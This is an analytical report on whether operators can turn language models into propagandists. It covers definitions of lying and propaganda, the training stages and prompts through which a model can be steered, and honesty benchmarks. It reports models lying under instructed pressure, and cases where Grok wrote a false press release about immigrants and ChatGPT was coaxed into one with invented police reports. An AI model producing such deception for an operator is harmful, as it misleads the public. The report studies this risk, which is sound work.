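# Whether AI systems can be made into propagandists, and how to test it

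## What lying, persuasion and propaganda are, and how a model is directed

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about politics, among other things. Governments, parties and movements have long used propaganda, organising speech, print and film to win people over to ends they had already chosen. This report is about whether the people who direct a model can make it serve as a propagandist, and how to test this.

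Writers disagree about whether AI systems can be made into propagandists. Some argue that advanced systems are poor tools for systematic political lying, because a model has no stake in who wins, learns from much the same evidence as other models, and works badly when its operator forces false beliefs on it. Others reply that propaganda mixes truth with falsehood, and that an operator can steer a capable system to argue for any side. "Operator" here means whoever directs a model, whether that is the company that developed it, its owner, a government, or a customer who writes its instructions.

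Much of this disagreement is about what words mean. People who think of propaganda as a series of lies and people who think of it as well-funded advocacy will draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

### Lies, misleading truths and indifference to truth

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but most start from a traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out its four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the statement is true, but the prisoner has still lied. A statement can also be a lie if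 nobody believes it.

Plenty of deception falls outside these conditions. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she also went out with him the night before. Her answer is a misleading truth, a true statement that the speaker chooses or frames so that the audience draws a false conclusion. Philosophers call this a palter. Silence also falls outside the conditions, because a silent person states nothing. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes passages in which Ellin, a philosopher, classes both misleading truths and deliberately withholding information as "deception" and keeps "lie" for statements that the speaker believes to be false.

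In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. A few count any statement meant to deceive, even a true one, and others also count withholding information. Still others don't require an intention to deceive. They give the example of a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant, without expecting anyone in the courtroom to believe it. The narrow definition works better for studying AI propaganda. If "lie" covered every misleading truth and every silence, the claim that models resist lying would be much stronger, and evidence about false statements would not bear on most of it.

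Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, describes a third thing, bullshit. A liar must think he knows what is true, and he must fit his falsehood in with the surrounding facts so that it is believable. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. He picks statements that suit his purpose, and will fake the context as well if he needs to. He hides his indifference to the truth from his audience, though his statements may all turn out to be true. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a person who indulges in it may lose the habit of attending to how things are. The essay offers no evidence for this psychological conjecture, but the distinction between lying and bullshit does not depend on it. Frankfurt also made a remark that fits chatbots rather well, that people produce bullshit whenever they have to talk about matters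 they know too little about.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is using communication, honest or not, to change what someone believes or wants. It includes both a doctor explaining a test result and a swindler deceiving a victim. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning.

Both verbs are needed because neither covers every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as popularly imagined. It fits badly with guilt trips, exaggeration and stoking fear, which most people would call manipulative even though the victim still reasons, but less well. A rival account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which covers deception and misdirection but not nagging and peer pressure,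 since these are done openly. No account is generally accepted, and Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and force is both important and difficult.

Accuracy does not settle whether a statement is manipulative either. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, or that it has a 10% fatality rate. Both figures report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. Philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this manipulates the patient. This makes it hard to count a chatbot's manipulative replies, because two careful raters could disagree about a reply even if neither has misread it.

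### Propaganda

Scholars still use the definition of propaganda that the French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave in *Propaganda* (1965). He defined it as a set of methods that an organised group uses to get a mass of people to take part in its actions, actively or passively, by manipulating them psychologically and binding them into an organisation. The aim is action, and changing opinions is at most a step towards it. He argued that propaganda must also be continuous and long-lasting, so he did not count a two-week election campaign, because none of the major techniques works in so short a time.

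Experienced propagandists keep their facts accurate because an opponent can expose a false one, according to Jacques Ellul's *Propaganda*, which rejects the popular view that propaganda is all lies. They lie instead about intentions and interpretations, which nobody can disprove, and say nothing about facts that would harm their cause. About a fifth of the directives that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, gave to the press between 1939 and 1944 were orders to keep silent on some subject. Ellul's propagandist must believe in the cause but not in the particular argument, and the organisation may ask him to argue the opposite tomorrow.

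Jason Stanley (2015), in *Propaganda Defined*, a chapter of his book *How Propaganda Works*, reaches a similar view of truth by a different argument. He argues that propaganda can be true and that a propagandist can be sincere, though people often assume otherwise. He imagines a non-Muslim American politician who announces that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true but serves to spread fear. One could object that it communicates a falsehood, namely that Muslims are dangerous. Stanley replies that a speaker may just rely on false beliefs the audience already holds, or convey an emotion, which is neither true nor false. On sincerity, he cites Victor Klemperer, the philologist who recorded the language of the Third Reich. Klemperer judged that Hitler believed what he said about the Jews and also used it with calculation.

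Stanley's own definition, given in *Precis of How Propaganda Works* (2016), is more specific. It distinguishes "supporting" propaganda, which uses a political ideal to stir emotion in the service of that ideal, from "undermining" propaganda, which invokes an ideal for a goal that damages it, as when the slaveholding states of the American South seceded in the name of freedom. Leiter and Leiter, in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, object that this is not propaganda in any sense familiar to most readers. *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017) finds the definitions contradictory, and both too wide and too narrow. But it accepts Stanley's claim that propaganda need not be false or misleading, which is the point that matters most here.

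A working definition, based on what the two accounts share, is that propaganda is organised, sustained communication that serves a political end chosen in advance, whether or not its individual claims are true. This leaves out Ellul's requirement that an organisation also act on people physically, through party cells or the threat of force, because that requirement would exclude chatbots by definition and leave nothing to investigate. The definition is also morally neutral, so a long and honest campaign for votes for women counts as propaganda.

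"Systematic" adds the requirement that many statements lean the same way across topics and audiences. Ten thousand answers on tax, crime, schools and history that all favour the same party amount to slant, a consistent lean in what a model says, leaves out or cites. A single warm answer about one party's tax plan may be an accident, so nobody can detect slant from one reply. Whether systematic lying also has to be consistent is less clear. On Frankfurt's account, each lie must fit the truths around it, so telling a thousand lies should be very hard. Ellul thought propaganda could be inconsistent, at least where it surrounds people all day, which a chatbot consulted twice a week does not do. Such propaganda can condemn today what it praised yesterday, because its audience has neither the time nor the strength to hold it to account.

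### Four hard examples

A campaign leaflet in which every sentence is true contains no lies. It contains misleading truths if the party chose the sentences so that voters would conclude something false, but not if the conclusion is sound. One leaflet is hardly a sustained effort, but if it is part of one with a fixed political end, it is propaganda whether or not it misleads voters.

A debate coach who argues whichever side she is assigned will often say things she believes are false, and say them as convincingly as she can. She is not lying, because her students know it is an exercise and she does not mean them to take her word for it. Frankfurt noticed something similar in "bull sessions", informal talks in which people try out opinions about politics or religion on the understanding that nobody will hold them to what they say. They may speak with little regard for truth, but they don't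 pretend otherwise. If somebody posts the coach's speech online as the testimony of a worried local mother, that person is deceiving readers, even though the text is unchanged. Writing debate speeches is ordinary work for a chatbot, and a speech may not reveal whether the operator wants it for a classroom or for a fake account, so a test that judges a model by its text alone may be unable to distinguish the two uses.

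The official who sincerely repeats a falsehood does not lie either. If the ministry that wrote his line knew it was false, the ministry lied and he passed the lie on. He is still spreading propaganda, and probably doing it well. According to Festenstein's review, Stanley aimed to explain how well-meaning people can produce propaganda without knowing it.

The hardest case is a chatbot that answers accurately but never raises one subject. Suppose it discusses a government's record on roads, hospitals and schools, with correct figures, but never brings up the prisons. It hasn't lied under the traditional definition, because it has made no false statement and that definition excludes lying by omission. Ellin counts the silence as deception if someone intends it to mislead. Whether it is propaganda depends on the reason for the silence. An operator who orders it to protect the government is doing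 what Goebbels did with his directives, but a gap in the training text could produce the same transcript. To tell the two apart, a tester needs either to see the operator's instructions or to compare how the chatbot treats other governments and their prisons.

### What it can mean for a model to lie

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. There is usually evidence of a politician's beliefs, such as old speeches, votes, letters, or what she told colleagues. A model has no settled public record of that kind, and it may answer the same question differently when the user changes the wording.

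*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, avoids this problem by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is intended to be accepted as true. For example, the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4%. A model has lied if it gives that figure when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in a press statement because its instructions favour the lower number. A model that says "below 5%" every time is wrong but honest. If a model's neutral answers conflict, it has no belief on the point under this definition and so cannot lie about it.

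The definition leaves open whether models "really" believe anything, which seems sensible because the dispute over propaganda doesn't depend on the answer. It is weaker on intent, which the benchmark does not check; its scenarios are ones in which a false statement would plausibly deceive a reader. But the traditional definition allows a person to lie to others through something that is not a person, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. On that view, the operator who orders the press statement is lying, whether or not the machine is. The benchmark adds a way to tell whether the model's output conflicts with the answers it gives when not under pressure, and the argument about resistance to lying depends on this conflict.

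*Can LLMs Lie* (2025), a study mainly of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, draws the boundary a little differently. It separates lying from hallucination, meaning a model's unprompted factual errors. It defines the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth) on simple factual questions, and the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent) on questions where the model knows the answer but has an incentive to give a false one. Taken literally, the second formula counts any reply that fails to state the truth, including gibberish, although the study's separate ten-point liar score gives gibberish fewer points than a convincing falsehood. Ren and colleagues record evasions separately from lies, so the two studies' lying rates are not comparable.

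Both are about plain falsehoods. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded omissions and claims that are subjective or widely disputed. Those choices were reasonable for a test of honesty, but if Ellul was right about where propagandists put their falsehoods, a model could score perfectly and still do most of a propagandist's work.

### How a model is made, and five places to direct it

Developers build a model in stages, and an operator can intervene at each of them or after them.

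The first place to direct a model is its pretraining data. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 if p was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a falsehood that the text repeats often enough is a good prediction. Whoever selects the text can add to it, filter it or reweight it, though this is slow and expensive at such a scale.

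A pretrained model continues documents. Post-training makes it behave like an assistant and gives the developer two more ways to direct it. The first is to write or collect requests paired with the desired kind of reply, then train the model further on them. This method can teach a party line as well as a polite tone. The second is to have human raters or a reward model (a second model trained to score replies) score the model's replies, then train it to make the high-scoring kind more likely. If the score measures only how much a reply persuades the reader, a convincing falsehood scores as high as an equally convincing truth. Training on such a score comes close to deliberately building in what Frankfurt described as indifference to truth.

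The remaining two places where an operator can direct a model, without changing its parameters, are the system prompt and the sources the model searches. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. It costs almost nothing, takes effect immediately, and is usually hidden from the user. Many chatbots also look up web pages or documents and write their answers from what they find, so an operator can shape the answers by choosing which sites the search covers, without giving the model any political instructions.

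A developer controls all five. A paying customer normally controls the system prompt and the sources, and can sometimes use a service to train the model further on their own examples. Anyone who downloads a model whose parameters the developer has published can post-train it themselves if they have the hardware. People with no access also have some influence, because they can publish text that developers later collect or that search tools later find.

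Where a model is directed also affects whether its false claims are lies. A system prompt that orders a false claim normally doesn't change the model's neutral answer, so the claim is a lie as Ren and colleagues define it. Training on false material may change the neutral answer, and then the model resembles the sincere official. Doctored search results fall in between. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that announce new evidence from their benchmark because such prompts may change what the model believes or make it less certain.

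They also found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose consistently with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). They infer that honesty scores depend more on design decisions and later training than on raw capability from pretraining. The models came from only five families, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the hope that models become honest simply by knowing more.

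### Four questions

"Can AI be a propagandist?" runs four questions together, and the evidence for one often says little about the next.

Propensity is what a model tends to do under ordinary instructions, including whether it will lie or write propaganda when asked. Ren and colleagues measured it for lies. Among ten leading models of early 2025, since superseded, the share of test cases in which the model lied under pressure ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. A written prompt was enough to obtain these lies.

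Whether an operator can make it do so is a question of capability, meaning what a determined operator can get out of a model by using all five places of control. A refusal in a chat window is weak evidence that an operator can't, because the model's owner can retrain it until it stops refusing.

Making a model follow a party line might also make it less competent or less consistent. It might start making mistakes in unrelated work, or tell one voter what it denied to another. If nobody wants to use the model for anything else, its propaganda will reach few people.

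Experimenters usually measure persuasion in percentage points, as the average shift in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade. Ellul held that we can learn nothing about propaganda from short experiments on a few subjects, because propaganda takes months or years to work, and that a survey answer does not predict what a person will do. He offered little evidence for this, but an experiment with one conversation and one questionnaire cannot prove him wrong.

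## The argument that AI systems resist systematic lying

In the spring of 2026 several writers argued that chatbots might undo some of the damage that social media had done to public debate, by drawing people back towards expert opinion and a shared set of facts. They were writing about public opinion, and most of them mention propaganda only in passing. Taken together, though, their essays supply an argument that AI systems make poor liars:

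1. A model has no stake in political outcomes, so it lacks the motive that leads people to lie about them.
2. Models learn from largely the same written record, so they converge on a similar and mostly accurate picture of the world.
3. An operator who forces a false picture on a model damages the model in other ways.
4. Users and buyers want accurate answers, so a model that spreads propaganda loses its audience.

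If all four premises hold, an operator will find it hard to get AI systems to lie systematically and hard to keep them doing it. Nobody in the group sets out the argument in this form or defends every premise.

### Premise 1: no stake, no motive

Writers usually leave implicit the premise that a model without ambitions has no reason to lie, and only suggest it by contrasting chatbots with people. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that social media moved influence from experts to ordinary people and that language models will move some of it back, an effect for which he coined the word "technocratising", according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). In a passage quoted by the blogger Noah Smith in *Save us, Digital Cronkite!*, which Asia Times republished, Williams calls human experts "often biased,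 partisan, and simply annoying" and says that chatbots pass on the same expertise without making the listener feel small. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that chatbots don't compete with people for prestige or sexual partners. Williams and the Vox article both use the contrast to explain why people accept correction from a chatbot, and neither states the premise about lying.

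The nearest thing to an outright statement of this argument is a remark by the economist Pierre Lemieux on the blog Econlib in November 2024, though he drew the opposite conclusion from it. He had asked four chatbots to imagine that the American president wanted a press release saying that Haitian immigrants were stealing and eating people's pets. He made clear in the request that the story was untrue, and gave the national interest as the reason for it. Gemini, Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT all refused. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which he tried the next day, advised the president against the release but then wrote it. One of Lemieux's readers got a similar release out of ChatGPT by telling it that police reports had confirmed three cases. Lemieux replied that such answers can't be trusted, because chatbots have "no incentives (except those implanted in them by their designers)".

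One attempt per chatbot, on models that their makers have long since replaced, cannot show how often this happens. The exception Lemieux makes in brackets matters more, because a model's designer, or the customer who writes its instructions, may have a stake in an election even if the model has none. The reader who invented the police reports supplied all the motive needed for the deception.

### Premise 2: one record, one picture

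In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews starts with an immigration officer's killing of a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis in January 2026. According to Vox, Elon Musk, who owns X, claimed that she had tried to run people over. X users asked Grok what the pictures showed, and its answers contradicted him. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar answers. He argues that the models all went through the same kind of pretraining on very similar text, so they are unlikely to disagree deeply about something as basic as what a picture shows. He calls chatbots a "converging" medium, like American television in the mid-1960s, when nine in ten of the sets in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts.

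Jerusalem Demsas, in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, adds reasons related to the industry. Few companies or states can pay for the computing that a leading model needs. The researchers come from a pool of a few thousand people who move between the same laboratories. Newspapers and academic publishers supply a much larger share of the training text than of the internet, and during post-training, developers teach models to defer to mainstream experts. She argues that even when a chatbot gets something wrong, it resembles a muddled Wikipedia editor more than a conspiracy theorist.

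Without quite noticing it, these writers disagree about what the models converge on. Smith thinks it is something like the average opinion of the country, because the training text comes from both Democrats and Republicans. Demsas and Williams think it is expert opinion. The political commentator Richard Hanania (2026), in *Will AI kill off populism?*, comes closest to saying that it is the truth. He compares models to two intelligent people who have the same sources and try in good faith to find out what is true, and who therefore end up closer in their politics than two people picked at random. This comparison assumes premise 1, since it works only if nothing biases the model toward a different answer. Average opinion, expert opinion and the truth also differ wherever most people or the experts are wrong.

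The best figures in these essays come from a study by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues, which several of the writers cite. It covers 1,671,841 fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity, a rival service, between February and September 2025. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Smith reports that on a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the human checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API did about as well as the humans.

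This was a hard test, because people mostly ask for a check when a claim is in dispute, and flat contradiction was fairly rare. Still, the two systems agreed on little more than half of the posts they both rated, which is far from a shared view. The evidence on values looks more consistent. Demsas cites an experiment in which her colleague Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to an OpenAI model, an Anthropic model and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found liberal, secular values in all three and across languages. In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch used survey data to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that they differ in subtle ways but all nudge people away from the extremes. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) objects that nobody has proved social media to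 be inherently polarising. That may be right, but the argument about lying relies only on the findings about chatbots.

However, people can share values and beliefs without those beliefs being accurate. Demsas acknowledges that the power to create a common reality doesn't make that reality true, and that someone could train the dominant AI to be hostile to liberal democracy. Smith concedes the same in a note. The television comparison ought to worry its supporters more than it does. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter, Howard K. Smith, for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Vox adds that the shared picture of the world that television created also helped the government wage a war based on lies. A medium that brings people's beliefs together can spread a systematic lie widely if the lie gets into the sources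 everyone relies on.

### Premise 3: a false picture does damage

Hanania argues that models go "haywire" when someone tries to give them a political bias. For example, Google told an early version of Gemini to add diversity to its pictures, and it produced images of black Nazis. When Musk tried to make Grok less "woke", it began to sound like Nazi social media accounts. Hanania concludes that there are limits to what a system can believe while remaining intelligent. He asks whether anyone could build a model that codes well and discusses everything sensibly but also ranks Libs of TikTok, a right-wing social media account, above the established press as a source. He clearly expects the answer to be no, but he cites no experiment.

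The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that, as far as anyone can tell, there is no way to make an AI friendly to Donald Trump's movement without also making it "vile and insane". He asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and its AI summary gave the answers most experts would give, which contradict what he describes as central Republican doctrines. Because the movement's positions conflict with informed opinion, he reasons, Musk could move Grok to the right only by getting it to accept conspiracy theories, and antisemitism came with them. Krugman says he has no expertise in the technology.

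Hanania expects a biased model to be worse at unrelated work, whereas Krugman expects it to become repellent, which could happen even if it still wrote excellent code. Their examples don't distinguish between these predictions. Google gave Gemini a clumsy instruction about pictures that misfired; it did not try to make the model believe anything false about German soldiers. The examples are also a biased sample, because both failures became famous for being grotesque, and an operator who had slanted a model gently and successfully would not appear in a list of disasters. Hanania notes that Grok now behaves much like its rivals but with "a more subtle Right-wing tilt", which sounds like a bias that did not wreck the model.

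This kind of resistance would also protect some causes much better than others. If the damage comes from a clash between the operator's position and the training text, an operator whose position agrees with the text should meet little resistance. Demsas describes that text as fundamentally left-leaning. On her account, a mainstream liberal party could have a model play down its opponents' best evidence in thousands of answers without straining the model.

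### Premise 4: people want accurate answers

Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), argues that AI companies hope to grow rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that this aim discourages partisan or misleading output, as do the legal and reputational risks of spreading dangerous falsehoods. Vox argues that a social media company loses nothing when a flat-earth video attracts viewers, but law firms and banks will not pay for a model that misreports case law, however entertaining it is. Vox allows that a company could in principle sell a model that is accurate at the office and flattering at home, but doubts that this would succeed, because bias is hard to inject without making the model less commercially useful. This part of premise 4 therefore depends on premise 3.

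Hanania argues that there is little market for a chatbot that advertises its bias, because hardly anyone wants to be brainwashed. He says a company that tilts its product to please Republicans will lose them to whichever model is most useful. He points to the "Freedom Phone", which conservative influencers promoted in 2021 at $500. It turned out to be a rebranded Chinese handset that normally sold for $119. He concludes that most people don't think about politics when they shop.

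I find his examples point the other way from where he takes them.

If shoppers ignore politics, they also won't abandon a useful model over its slant unless the slant makes it less useful, and then the argument depends on premise 3 again. He also observes that partisan hacks present themselves as truth-tellers. An audience that insists on accuracy will avoid an open propagandist, but it may stay for years with one who hides the bias. The reader of propaganda is also often not the customer. A government that pays for a model to defend its record will be satisfied with one that does, even if its citizens would have preferred something else.

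Some users may not want accuracy at all. Matthews says that flattery worries him most, since a chatbot that comes to agree with each user pulls people apart and, in the worst cases, supports delusions. He is inclined to think that this happens to a minority of users after very long exchanges, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to train the flattery out, but he admits that he doesn't know. Vox suggests that a company losing the competition for business customers might deliberately use flattery to keep people talking.

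### A liar can have an accurate picture

Premises 2 and 3 are about what a model takes to be true, but a model can lie, in Ren and colleagues' sense, without being wrong about the world. If its operator orders the lies in the system prompt, premise 3 does not apply. Premise 2 may even help the operator, since Frankfurt's liar has to keep track of the facts.

Hanania grants that someone could direct a highly intelligent system to act as an effective partisan, and that today's models can already play the part. His only answer is that few people would choose to listen, so his argument depends entirely on premise 4. Demsas concedes in a footnote that a user can get the strongest case for or against any position, whether or not it is true. She replies that varied output is compatible with central control, since printing presses produced all sorts of books while a few institutions decided what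 they could print. That is a fair point about centralisation, but it does not lessen the worry about propaganda, and she leaves open who will control the few companies at the centre. Vox describes the bad case, in which an authoritarian government programs the major platforms to endorse its own account of events.

### Three versions of the conclusion

The claim that AI systems resist systematic lying can mean three things. The strong version is that nobody can make a model lie systematically. The middle version is that an operator can, but only with some loss of competence or credibility. The weak version is that models don't lie systematically unless somebody sets out to make them.

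None of these writers really defends the strong version. Krugman describes a very serious drawback, and only for one political movement, though he sounds as if he is making the stronger claim. Hanania defends the middle version. He hedges his boldest claim, that you can't make an AI worth using while telling it to accept Musk's view of politics, with "arguably", and the words "worth using" make it a claim about how useful the AI would be, not whether it could be built. Vox takes much the same view. Demsas thinks it "quite hard" to turn models against mainstream liberal ideas, but says a sustained effort and a few hundred million dollars might produce a model that is both anti-woke and useful. For her, the main obstacle may be the cost, and governments have money.

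Matthews and Williams defend a claim closer to the weak version. Matthews says models behave basically the same way for everyone until a user prompts them or gives them context. Williams, as Hvylya quotes him, calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the flow of information.

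A single well-documented case of a model that lied for its operator for months, and kept both its abilities and its audience, would refute the strong version. Such a case could not refute the weak version, which is only about models that nobody has directed, but this also means the weak version offers little protection against a propagandist, who would direct the model. The middle version is the one worth testing. That requires measuring how much worse a model becomes, at which tasks and in whose judgment, when its operator makes it follow a political line, and none of these essays contains such a measurement.

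## Whether having no political stake gives a system a reason to refuse

Premise 1, that a model with no political ambitions has no motive to lie, rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that there is only one kind of stake, and the second is that a speaker with no motive to lie has a motive to refuse when someone else orders the lie. The premise sounds plausible because most political liars plainly want something. A minister lies to keep her job, and an activist lies so that his side will win, so lying seems pointless without such an ambition.

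### Interests, preferences and incentives from an owner

A stake can be an interest, meaning that a political outcome would leave the speaker better or worse off. Today's models seem to have no ordinary political interests. A model pays no taxes, has no children at school and doesn't lose its job when the government changes. Laws about AI may be an exception, since they could determine how long a model stays in service or who may alter it. However, philosophers dispute whether a model can be better or worse off at all.

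A stake can also be a preference, meaning a steady tendency to choose one outcome over another whether or not the chooser benefits. Many people, for example, vote for policies that will cost them money. Researchers have looked for preferences in models by making the models choose between outcomes, but disagree about what the choices mean.

Finally, a speaker's incentive can come from someone else. A model's owner decides which replies to reward in post-training, so a company that needs a government's goodwill can train its model to protect that government, even if the model has no stake in the matter. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information reproduces itself this way in what models refuse to discuss. The researchers had models label requests by whether they would mobilise people, then checked which requests the models refused. Three models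 together refused 127 (20.6%) of the 618 items they had themselves labelled non-mobilising. The paper treats this figure as provisional because the labels come from a test in Chinese and the refusals from one in English.

Refusals like these work much like Goebbels's orders to keep silent. A tester who counts every refusal as resistance to propaganda will therefore misclassify some that serve it.

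Of the three, an interest is what models most clearly lack. It also matters least to an operator, who has interests of his own.

### What indifference removes

Suppose an operator orders a model to make a false political claim, and its choice depends on the political outcome, on following instructions and on not deceiving people. Let p be the weight on the outcome, and Δ the amount by which the lie would move the outcome in the direction the model favours, so that Δ is negative if the lie helps the other side. Let i be the weight on following instructions and h the weight on not deceiving. The model lies when

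pΔ + i > h.

If the model doesn't care who wins, p is zero and the first term drops out. The model then lies whenever i > h, whichever party gives the order. Its indifference removes a motive to refuse as well as a motive to lie.

In an invented example, i is 5 and h is 4. For a partisan model, pΔ is 5 when the lie helps its own side and −5 when it helps the other. The partisan model obeys an order to lie for its own side, because 10 is more than 4, and refuses an order to lie for the other side, because 0 is less than 4. An indifferent model obeys both orders, because 5 is more than 4. An operator who wants one system that will lie for any paying client should therefore prefer the indifferent model.

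If h is raised to 6, the indifferent model refuses both orders, while the partisan one still lies for its own side. So premise 1 is right about a model that already puts honesty above obedience, since it has no political passion that could outweigh its honesty. But that honesty has to come from something other than political indifference. A developer could also make honesty a fixed rule that no instruction can override, which amounts to an extremely large h.

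The inequality only describes a pattern of choices, and a real model need not calculate it. It also simplifies that pattern, because h should presumably be smaller for a mild exaggeration than for an invented massacre.

A printing press has no political stake in what it prints, but that doesn't make it a poor tool for propaganda. It can print a forged confession as readily as a hymn book. A hired advocate is a closer comparison to an AI model. She argues for whoever hires her, and she is available to both sides because she is indifferent to the result. If she won't lie to the court, it is because her profession forbids it and she could lose her licence. A model may have learned a similar rule in training, but the company that now wants it to lie may have written that rule. Ellul's propagandist has to be ready to argue the opposite tomorrow, which a committed partisan would find harder than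 either the advocate or the model would.

### Zeal

Defenders of the premise can reply that this misdescribes how human propaganda works. A regime cannot dictate every lie, so it depends on believers who embellish the official story, spread it to their neighbours and keep going when nobody is checking. In these cases there is no order, so i is zero in the inequality. With h back at 4, the partisan still lies, since 5 is more than 4, but the indifferent model does not, so a system without zeal should lie only when instructed to.

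That is a real difference, but a system prompt applies to every conversation until someone changes it, and a model can work out the details from a general instruction. When Lemieux asked for his press release about Haitian immigrants, he specified only the accusation. Grok's draft, as recorded in Econlib, also falsely claimed that the administration was "working closely with local law enforcement agencies" on the incidents. Press releases about crime waves usually contain such a sentence, and a model that has learned how they are written will supply one.

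Zeal also makes people work harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, and had a panel of other models judge the results blind. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the result in 76.8% of the comparisons that were not ties. The improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. None of the tasks involved lying, so the result may not carry over completely to propaganda, but it suggests that an operator can get a model to put more effort into its writing just by asking.

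The reply is still right that somebody has to order the system to produce propaganda. That order leaves evidence, such as a system prompt, a set of training examples or a list of approved sources, which an auditor or a disgruntled employee may find. A ministry whose staff believe the propaganda may have no such evidence in its files.

### Whether models are in fact indifferent

The argument so far has assumed that p is zero. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models prefer, using 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

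They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x), meaning roughly how highly the model ranks it, and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as the gap between the averages grows relative to the noise. If a single ranking of this kind predicts a model's choices well, the choices are coherent.

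Larger models made more coherent choices. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. The models' rankings also grew more alike as they became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. They also compared the models' rankings of 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, which they simulated with a Llama model. Most of the AI models were close together, in a position the researchers describe as consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

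If this is right, models are not indifferent, so premise 1 does not describe them accurately. Premises 1 and 2 are also harder to treat as separate supports for the argument, because the shared record that is supposed to give models an accurate picture of the world may also give them political preferences.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent between the two options. Of the objections to the method, this is the most relevant to premise 1, since a test that forbids indifference is a poor way to find out whether a model is indifferent. Khan and colleagues also asked five leading models of the time survey questions, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These trivial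 changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar effects from changing the language of the prompt or the order of the questions, and argues that a model's preferences change with the deployment setting.

The formula measures the gap between two outcomes in units of noise, so a model that leans slightly but consistently towards one party gets the same probability as a model with a strong commitment. A forced choice shows which way a model leans and how reliably, but it is a weaker guide to how much the model would give up for the outcome, which is what p stands for.

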